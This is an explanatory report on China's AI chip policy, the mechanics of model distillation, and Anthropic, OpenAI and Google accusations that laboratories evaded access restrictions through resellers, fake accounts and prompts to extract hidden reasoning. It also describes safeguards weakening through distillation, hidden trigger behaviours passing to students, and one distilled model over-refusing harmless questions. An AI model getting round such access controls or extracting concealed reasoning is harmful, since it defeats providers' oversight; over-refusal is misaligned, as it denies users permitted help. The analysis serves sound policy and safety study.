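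Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that the "very small quantity" Kessler described included chips sent to Hong Kong.

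In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the FT story, reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to leave room for Chinese chipmakers. They could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

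Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had about 10,000 each (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). So some chips reached the mainland in 2026, probably tens of thousands. By Lee's test, the hawks were winning. They had conceded enough to ease the shortage slightly at a few favoured companies, but too little to threaten Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

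Nvidia's reported sales seem too low to account for the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered the whole stockpile, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales elsewhere or not yet recorded them, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

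On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to open the Chinese market, had resigned the week before amid allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* linked the allegations to closer scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) found the new management markedly more cautious about the country. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

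Beijing's import limits may also have made further shipments pointless, and public evidence doesn't establish which reason mattered more. Nvidia could afford to stop, since the licensed Chinese sales were about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it reported for the quarter.

### Chinese models on Chinese chips

For self-reliance to work, Chinese companies must be able to build good models without Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 uses Huawei chips, but that could mean it was trained on them or only that it uses them to answer users' questions. Training a large model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and a fault or a slow connection between them can delay the whole job. Answering questions is easier to divide among separate machines, so a company can train a model on Nvidia's chips and serve its customers on Huawei's. This would reduce China's need for American chips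 in daily use, but the company would still need them to train its next model.

V4's Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion. Models this large show that Chinese companies can assemble a great deal of computing power, but their size doesn't show whose chips supplied it. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres until Washington began to restrict this in November.

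Huawei connects large numbers of its weaker chips into systems such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it displayed at the Shanghai conference in July. This can make up for much of the difference in speed, but it takes more electricity and more equipment that can fail. Lee wrote in May that China's top AI companies still wanted American computing power, especially for work where domestic chips offered "no real substitute". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Chinese suppliers could corner the market without matching American chips if the government kept those chips in Hong Kong.

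Success at self-reliance could also lead Beijing to limit the open cooperation that Ding promised in the same speech. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have won users abroad by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download. The October draft could restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, a threshold that Kimi K3 would exceed but V4 Pro would not. The limits on cooperation would begin if the ministries kept that threshold and applied it to free downloads.

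### What the policy cost and what it gained

The policy hurt China's AI companies most. Trivium estimated in April that they earned roughly one-hundredth as much as their American rivals, and it reported months of complaints that the industry lacked the chips even to serve its existing customers. It called the refusal of the H200 "a huge mistake" because the policy protected chipmakers by depriving their only customers of the chips they needed. The shortage can't explain the whole revenue gap, since Chinese companies also charge less and give many models away. But it still hurt them, because a company that can't serve its customers loses income it could have spent on research or on Huawei's chips.

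Official statistics give a more positive picture. At the Fuzhou summit, the National Data Administration put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) and its share of the world's AI patents at 60%, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026). But these figures do not address the complaint, because the industry's size does not show how much model developers earn, and a patent count does not measure how well China could manage without foreign chips.

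The cost of refusing American capital is harder to estimate. Investors including Tencent found $2 billion to buy back Manus, so a well-known company could raise money without new American backers. Lesser-known laboratories may struggle more, because their revenue does not cover their computing costs and they depend on investors. Each group of investors that the government excludes gives the rest more bargaining power.

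Self-reliance gave Beijing protection against decisions made in Washington. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist quoted in the Atlantic Council's *What did Trump and Xi accomplish?* (2026), thinks Chinese policymakers were ready "to absorb short-term pain" for later insulation from American control over chips. In April 2025 Washington suddenly required a licence even for the weaker H20, and Nvidia's chips disappeared from the Chinese market for a time. In 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted access to models, directing Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful ones, though it later lifted the restriction.

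After Nvidia withdrew in November, the hawks could say they had been right. A company that had planned its next two years around the H200 would have lost its supplier within ten months of the first licences, for reasons it could not control. But the withdrawal also supports the boosters, because Washington can stop future deliveries but can't easily switch off chips already running in Chinese data centres. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, Chinese companies could have used them for years, even after Nvidia withdrew.

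The better argument for keeping Nvidia's chips out is that engineers who work with them write code for Nvidia's software, and moving that code to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Chinese chipmakers also need large orders and demanding customers to improve. These reasons justify reserving part of the market for domestic suppliers, but they don't obviously justify leaving hundreds of thousands of finished chips in a city that can't power them while Chinese companies turn customers away.

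### A goal older than the chip controls

China was pursuing self-reliance before American pressure made it more urgent. The 2015 industrial plan Made in China 2025 aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials within ten years. In the summer of 2022, the party secretary of Tianjin, Li Hongzhong, told an AI congress that China should strengthen independent innovation and make breakthroughs in core technologies (China Daily, 2022). The United States did not restrict AI chips until that October.

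Chinese commentators put the start of the pressure earlier. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, opens with the first Trump administration and its 2019 decision to put Huawei on the Entity List. On that view, Li was already responding to American policy in 2022. The Huawei listing did show Chinese leaders that Washington could cut a major company off from its suppliers, but it can't explain a plan from 2015.

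The US export controls made Beijing willing to give up more for self-reliance. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy the best American chips, and officials could praise independent innovation without having to stop those purchases. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy better chips elsewhere, and they weakened the position of anyone in Beijing who argued that relying on imports was safe.

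After Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 for months and then let in a small fraction of what Washington allowed. This suggests that self-reliance was not only a response to the controls, but it doesn't prove it, because Washington kept its limits on Nvidia's best chips and could withdraw the H200 licences at any time. Chinese officials had already watched it restrict the H800 and then the H20, so uncertain access to a third chip gave them little reason to stop building their own.

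## How does distillation copy a model's abilities?

In distillation, a student model learns to respond as a teacher model would. Experiments show that the student can learn mathematics and coding skills this way, especially if the teacher's reasoning is visible. The student learns safe behaviour much less reliably.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that a sentence begins "The cat slept on the" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "sofa" 0.7, "bed" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in which p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's:

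D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

In the example this comes to

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training adjusts the student's parameters in small steps to reduce it. For a whole text, the training loss is the sum of the divergences at every token (*Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, 2026).

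*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave distillation its name and built on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to serve many users. They saw that the probabilities the large "teacher" model gives to wrong answers are informative too. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the chance it gives to a carrot. A smaller "student" model trained only on the correct label, "BMW", doesn't get this information.

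The probabilities the teacher gives to unlikely words can be too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by a number T, the "temperature", before converting them into probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the unlikely words count for more.

Researchers tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match a larger network's softened probabilities. The larger network made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned their shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the larger network gave to images of other digits.

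### Which uses are permitted

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, as Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Chinese companies do this too. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models in different fields for V4 and then had a single model learn from all of them. A company that owns the teacher model can train the student on the teacher's full output probabilities.

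Developers can also train a model on data from one that someone else has published. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. The legal research group LawAI notes that Kratsios, who signed the White House accusation, has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

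The leading American companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Toner describes a breach as a contractual violation, and says academics who distil for research are mostly within accepted practice if they don't build a commercial competitor. Enforcement used to be light. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models in the United States, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that academics worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, but no smaller developer ever faced action. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds a second ground for complaint, since the company does not sell access to Claude in China. These cases can all involve the same technique, but they differ in who owns the teacher model and what the developer agreed to.

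### What an outsider can do with text alone

To match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs the full list at each step, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Closed models usually meet neither condition. *SODA* (2026) points out that a customer of GPT-5 or Claude gets only text. If the teacher writes "sofa", the student learns that "sofa" came next but not how likely "bed" or "roof" was. A developer could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times and counting the answers, but a long answer has thousands of steps and every request costs money.

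The outsider also needs a model to train. Toner stresses that no one can steal a whole model through distillation, because it replaces only part of the work of training one. By contrast, a thief who copied the parameter file would have the whole model at once.

A developer can still use the teacher's text in three main ways. The simplest is to collect the teacher's answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student to reproduce the rest. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls training on the teacher's responses the standard approach.

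The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Because the student learns from answers it wrote itself, it need not pick up the teacher's style. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading. According to Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, OpenAI reported a similar use of its models, to filter data and simulate human feedback.

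Finally, the teacher can write problems for the student's reinforcement learning, which needs a large supply of them. These can be programming tasks with tests that show whether the code works. The student attempts each problem and a program checks the result, so the student doesn't need the teacher's solutions and can find better ones.

### Why written-out reasoning is worth more than answers

Reasoning models write out their steps before answering. A student model trained only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, such as 204, has a few tokens to learn from and no information about the method. A full solution may run to thousands of tokens and shows how the teacher model split up the problem, checked a result and abandoned a wrong approach.

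*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured the difference on tasks such as finding and changing things on websites. A student trained on the teacher's actions and reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks, while one trained on the actions alone completed 33.6%. When the researchers let the teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, think for longer, the new student completed only 24.4%. They attribute the drop to the teacher doing more of its reasoning in hidden form and leaving shorter summaries in the text for the student to learn from.

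This gives companies a reason to hide their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Hiding it offers only limited protection, because developers can train on substitutes. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which student models learned more from artificially reconstructed reasoning than from answers alone.

A provider can instead show reasoning that is harder to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested rewritten reasoning on two fairly capable student models, and both did worse after training on it than after training on the original. The rewriting had to be a separate step, because when the researchers only told the teacher to write in dense, obscure language, the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of normal.

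### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison comes from DeepSeek. The company took a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba and trained two versions of it. One learned from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, using a set of 800,000 samples. The other had no teacher and went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the share of problems that each solved in a single attempt:

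| Test | Learned from R1 | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student that learned from a teacher scored higher on every test, with the largest margins in competition mathematics and programming. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model one score for a whole attempt, while a worked solution gives it something to learn at every token. A small model may also rarely find a good strategy by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such models can carry out strategies they would never have discovered.

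The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek had to pay that itself, but a company that distils someone else's model doesn't have to pay to train the original.

A model can learn to reason well without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, without any worked examples, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its score on the same competition test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, higher than the distilled student's. R1-Zero was far larger than the student, though, and when DeepSeek first tried the same method on much smaller models, they did not improve meaningfully. The company concluded that distillation is effective and takes little computing power, but going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

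The researcher Beren Millidge puts more weight on that second point. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that a teacher's text mostly gives a model a better starting point, and that the big gains come later, when the model practises on its own attempts. Lambert agrees that this stage needs the student's own output, and says that generating it takes most of the stage's computing power. Their argument describes a large laboratory's situation better than DeepSeek's experiment does, because a large laboratory has the computing power for that practice. But a better starting point still saves time, and a teacher can also help during the practice by grading attempts or writing exercises.

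### The limits of imitation

Copying answers can make a student sound more capable than it is. *Imprinting* (2026) cites work by Gudibande and colleagues finding that imitating a teacher's outputs does not necessarily reproduce the teacher's abilities. DeepSeek's results don't contradict this, because its student learned from long worked solutions, started from a strong base model and was tested in fields where R1 excelled. Short chat answers give a student much less method to learn.

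The teacher has to be good at the particular task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers of the same size, a reasoning model and an ordinary one, on summarising articles. The reasoning model's student scored 18.7 points higher than the same student without distillation, while the ordinary model's student gained 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

Distillation can also make a student model worse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models of similar size from different families trained on each other's data, and their reasoning declined in every pairing. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly harm a student. A laboratory that collects millions of answers from a competitor therefore still has to work out which of them help. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* favours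 sanctions but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign gained.

Distillation can copy some traits that nobody chose to transfer. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up some of their teachers' test performance by training only on lists of numbers the teachers had written. The researchers also gave teachers a hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, while those trained on the teachers' full output probabilities could inherit considerably more. A teacher's constant behaviour is hard to keep out of its text, but behaviour limited to rare circumstances may never appear there.

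### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. This is to be expected because a developer who wants coding skill sends the teacher coding questions, which it has almost no occasion to refuse. The student's training data then contains almost no refusals for it to copy.

Training on harmless material can weaken a student model's existing safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that such training made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to help with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student acquired its teacher's reasoning ability but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

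Copying refusals directly does not always solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became easier to manipulate after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. A refusal contains the teacher model's response but not how it distinguished a dangerous request from an innocent one.

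Other results are more encouraging. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a distilled model with an ordinary one. In one privacy test, the distilled model leaked information in 50% of cases, while the ordinary model did so in 97%. However, the distilled model expressed stereotypes about twice as often and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5% for the other. Researchers can also transfer safety deliberately. The student models in *SafeSteer* (2026) learned from a teacher that refused nearly everything, but they still answered harmless questions normally.

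Distillation can't copy the separate filters that companies use to check requests and answers, because those filters aren't part of the model. According to DeepSeek's own figures, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time when tested with prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 4.3% with DeepSeek's filter. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filter.

Anthropic's claim therefore fairly describes what happens if the student's developer does nothing beyond distillation. It does not show that a particular Chinese model is unsafe, because the developer may have added safety training. Most of these experiments also used small student models, and a large laboratory could get different results.

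### How to tell that a model was distilled

DeepSeek's V3 tends to identify itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood cites as a sign of how heavily the company relied on OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because the web is full of text by and about ChatGPT, and a model can learn the name from that text.

A more careful test compares a model with its own earlier version. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect text from several possible teachers and measure how well the newer and older models predict it. If the newer model improves much more on one teacher's text than on the others', that teacher is the likely source. Testing only the newer model works badly, because some teachers write more predictable text than others.

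Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models from known teachers, and the method identified the right teacher every time. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace. The method also correctly identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven published models.

It was harder to tell whether a model had been trained on any of the candidate teachers at all. A threshold set using the laboratory's own student models was correct for 85.5% of them but for only 53.6% of published models. Recalibrating it on similar published models raised the second figure to 92.9%. The method could also identify the wrong teacher when tested with a kind of teacher that the calibration had not included.

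The method never identified the teacher when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, which is the case where the American companies most need it to work. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' full reasoning from customers. They could use it in the test, but a student that never saw that reasoning may show little trace of it.

When Rawat and colleagues tried the method on R1, OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model ranked near the top, which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. But when they tried it on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the top two were R1 and the same Alibaba model. They had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to compare it with, and models now learn from one another so often that a resemblance may be indirect. They present both results as exploratory.

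A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its model's text in advance. A watermark slightly changes which words the model chooses, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a computer can find. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained students on watermarked text and later detected the mark in about 80% of what they wrote, compared with just over 1% for students trained on unmarked text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) chooses the teacher's words specifically so that a student will absorb the pattern, with less damage to the quality of the text. Watermarks can't help with text that a provider sold before it began marking, and further training can weaken them. They would probably also fail to expose a competitor that used the teacher only to grade answers or write exercises, since the student would then learn mostly from its own words.

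The provider's own records can fill some of these gaps. They contain customers' questions and the model's answers, so investigators can test a suspect model on those exact questions. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) develops this approach. The approach works only if the provider can first identify which accounts belonged to the company it suspects.

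## What did Anthropic and OpenAI say they found, and how good is the evidence?

Anthropic and OpenAI said Chinese companies had used disguised access to collect answers from their models. Anthropic gave a count for each company it accused, while press accounts of OpenAI's memo contain no counts. There is good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale and fairly good evidence that Chinese laboratories were responsible, but little evidence of how much this improved their models. Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on their own records of customers' requests, which they have not published.

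### OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek

OpenAI sent its memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. Its main claim was that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). OpenAI said the accounts used "obfuscated third-party routers", which hide who sent a request by relaying it to the model, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically for distillation.

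Bloomberg, in a story carried by the Taipei Times, also reported that OpenAI had found networks of unauthorised resellers. OpenAI linked most of the distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia. Neither news agency reports how many accounts or queries were involved, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's staff collected thousands of answers or hundreds of millions.

OpenAI also doesn't explain in the quoted passages how it knew what the answers were for. Companies write code to query a competitor's model when they test it, and a DeepSeek engineer running an ordinary test would also have had to get around the access restrictions. OpenAI may have better evidence in its records, but the press accounts do not include it.

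OpenAI and Microsoft had begun investigating DeepSeek a year earlier, soon after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek's own paper on R1 described using external data, but that data need not have come from OpenAI. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, calls the memo "new evidence", but the contents it describes are OpenAI's allegations.

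### Google's report named no Chinese company

Google published its own findings on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The senders told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to make it reveal its hidden reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, so the senders may have gained little.

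Google blamed such attempts on "researchers and private sector companies globally" and did not single out any company or country. In the report, Google did accuse Chinese state-backed hackers of misusing Gemini, but for spying and cyberattacks.

Others have nevertheless cited Google's report as evidence against China. Toner told senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all detected attacks "carried out by Chinese AI firms", and Mahmood lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese competitors. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* correctly noted that Google had not named any group. Google may know more than it published, but its report supports only the claim that people try to copy Gemini.

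### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation on 23 February. It reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and broke that total down by company.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it was after, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
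| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer control, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek accounts for by far the smallest share, but its requests were the most revealing. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces worked solutions for training even when a model's real reasoning is hidden. Others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

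Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. This is consistent with an effort to train on the outputs of the best available model, although ordinary customers also switch quickly to better models.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that spread requests over many fake accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic's total of 24,000 accounts includes that network, most of them belonged to a single reseller. Anthropic would have had to separate the laboratories' requests from everyone else's, and it did not explain how.

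### What the numbers amount to

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which is not a remarkable amount. A coding agent calls the model again at almost every step, so one busy programmer could reach 670 exchanges within days. But use varied widely across accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each.

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. If each contained 2,000 tokens, counting both the question and the answer, the total would be

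16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

A model first learns language and general knowledge in pretraining, from a large collection of text. Toner says the collections used for leading models run to several trillion words. If a collection held 10 trillion tokens, a round figure chosen for illustration, the Claude exchanges would equal about 0.3% of it. If long coding tasks pushed the average exchange to 20,000 tokens, they would equal about 3%.

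The Chinese models therefore can't have learned most of what they know from these exchanges. But the exchanges could have mattered a great deal, because developers train on another model's answers mainly after pretraining, when it takes far less data to change a model's abilities. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to pass much of R1's reasoning skill to a smaller model. MiniMax's exchanges total about 16 times that number, Moonshot's about four times, and DeepSeek's about a fifth.

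This second comparison probably makes the campaigns look larger than they were. Many of DeepSeek's samples were complete worked solutions, but an exchange with a coding agent may be one small step in a task. If each task took 50 exchanges, MiniMax would have collected data on about 260,000 tasks.

Anthropic went further and concluded that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its counts can't establish that. Measuring the benefit would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them, which only the Chinese companies could easily do. Toner considers the evidence of distillation strong, but she told senators that public information does not show how much it has helped Chinese companies. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept up.

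### How Anthropic linked the requests to the companies

Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence". It compared IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), examined the technical infrastructure behind the accounts, and used request metadata, such as the time of a request and the account it came from. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

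The metadata is probably the strongest of these, since Anthropic says it led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched senior people at Moonshot. IP addresses are less useful when customers reach Claude through a reseller, because Anthropic may see the reseller's address instead of theirs. The match with MiniMax's product plans is supporting evidence at best, since AI companies release models so often that some overlap is likely.

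Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released only its conclusions, a list of the kinds of evidence it had, and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones. It did not publish the names, addresses or request logs, or say when most of the activity took place or which details matched. It had reason to withhold these, because precise details would help resellers avoid detection and naming employees could expose innocent people, but readers have to take the identification largely on trust.

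No outside investigator is known to have checked the evidence. The companies that corroborated parts of Anthropic's account are unnamed, and some may be competitors that also want to stop distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now share information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. This lets them check one another's findings privately. Toner's testimony isn't independent confirmation either, since she cites the three companies' own disclosures. She also sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

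None of the three accused companies had responded publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed reported the accusation, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo. The companies had initially offered no other explanation for the requests, though their silence isn't an admission.

Anthropic could directly observe a large number of coordinated accounts sending these requests, so its evidence is strongest on that point. It had to infer who controlled the accounts, and it could not see what happened to the answers after it sent them.

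### Ordinary use, testing and distillation

Some of the requests could have been for testing. AI companies regularly test competitors' models by automatically sending them thousands of similar questions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover 150 runs of a 1,000-question test. Developers also measure a model's quality by having another model grade its answers, so the grading requests are ambiguous too. The requests for Claude to invent the reasoning behind a finished answer are harder to explain as testing.

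Testing can't plausibly explain MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, but some of them might have come from ordinary programming. Claude is popular with programmers, and engineers at a Chinese laboratory would have had to go through a reseller to use it.

Anthropic says distillation has a recognisable pattern, with requests that arrive in huge numbers, repeat the same structure and concentrate on the few skills most useful for training. Its example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic argues that such a request is innocent on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

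This is a sensible way to look for distillation, but Anthropic did not say how often the method flags legitimate customers. Toner expects measures against distillation to catch some legitimate use. A customer flagged by mistake usually loses an account, but in this case the mistake could contribute to an accusation against a named foreign company.

### The companies' interests

Both accusers had money at stake. Many Chinese models are free to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their best models and have spent billions of dollars building them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well Anthropic could defend its lead as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would rather blame copying than concede that its competitors are good at research. But the disclosures were awkward for Anthropic,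 because it was telling investors that competitors could get past its defences millions of times.

Anthropic also used the February post to argue for US limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. It said distillation strengthens the case for these limits because collecting answers on this scale requires advanced chips.

That argument is only partly convincing. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need advanced chips to collect Claude's answers, because Claude doesn't run on the laboratory's computers. Training a model on 32 billion tokens takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to pretrain it. Chips matter more if the laboratory uses Claude to write exercises or grade answers, because its own model must then make huge numbers of attempts.

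Critics also pointed out that American companies had trained their models on other people's work. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that many people found Anthropic's first complaint about copying ironic because the company had trained on large amounts of copyrighted material. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's description of extraction as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

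OpenAI replies that distillation has legitimate uses, but that customers may not use its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models". Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method and objects to fake accounts and to breaches of its terms and regional limits. Neither reply settles the question of fairness, since authors whose books were used to train the models had not agreed to that either. The criticism weakens the American companies' moral case, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese laboratories sent the requests.

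### The accusation against Alibaba

Anthropic's later accusations involved much larger numbers. In a letter to senators dated 10 June and seen by Reuters (2026), it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that makes the Qwen models, of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond.

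In September Anthropic raised the figure again, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (Jayaprakash, 2026, Reuters). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day. That is about 850 per account, more than the average account in the February disclosure sent in total. At 2,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 3% of the illustrative pretraining collection.

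The June and September counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both are right, at least 122 million of the exchanges took place after 5 June, an average of more than 2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace after Anthropic discovered it, which would mean that Anthropic's defences were failing, or Anthropic later linked Alibaba to traffic it had missed or left out in June, which would mean that its early counts can be far too low.

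### Customers' conversations sent to Claude

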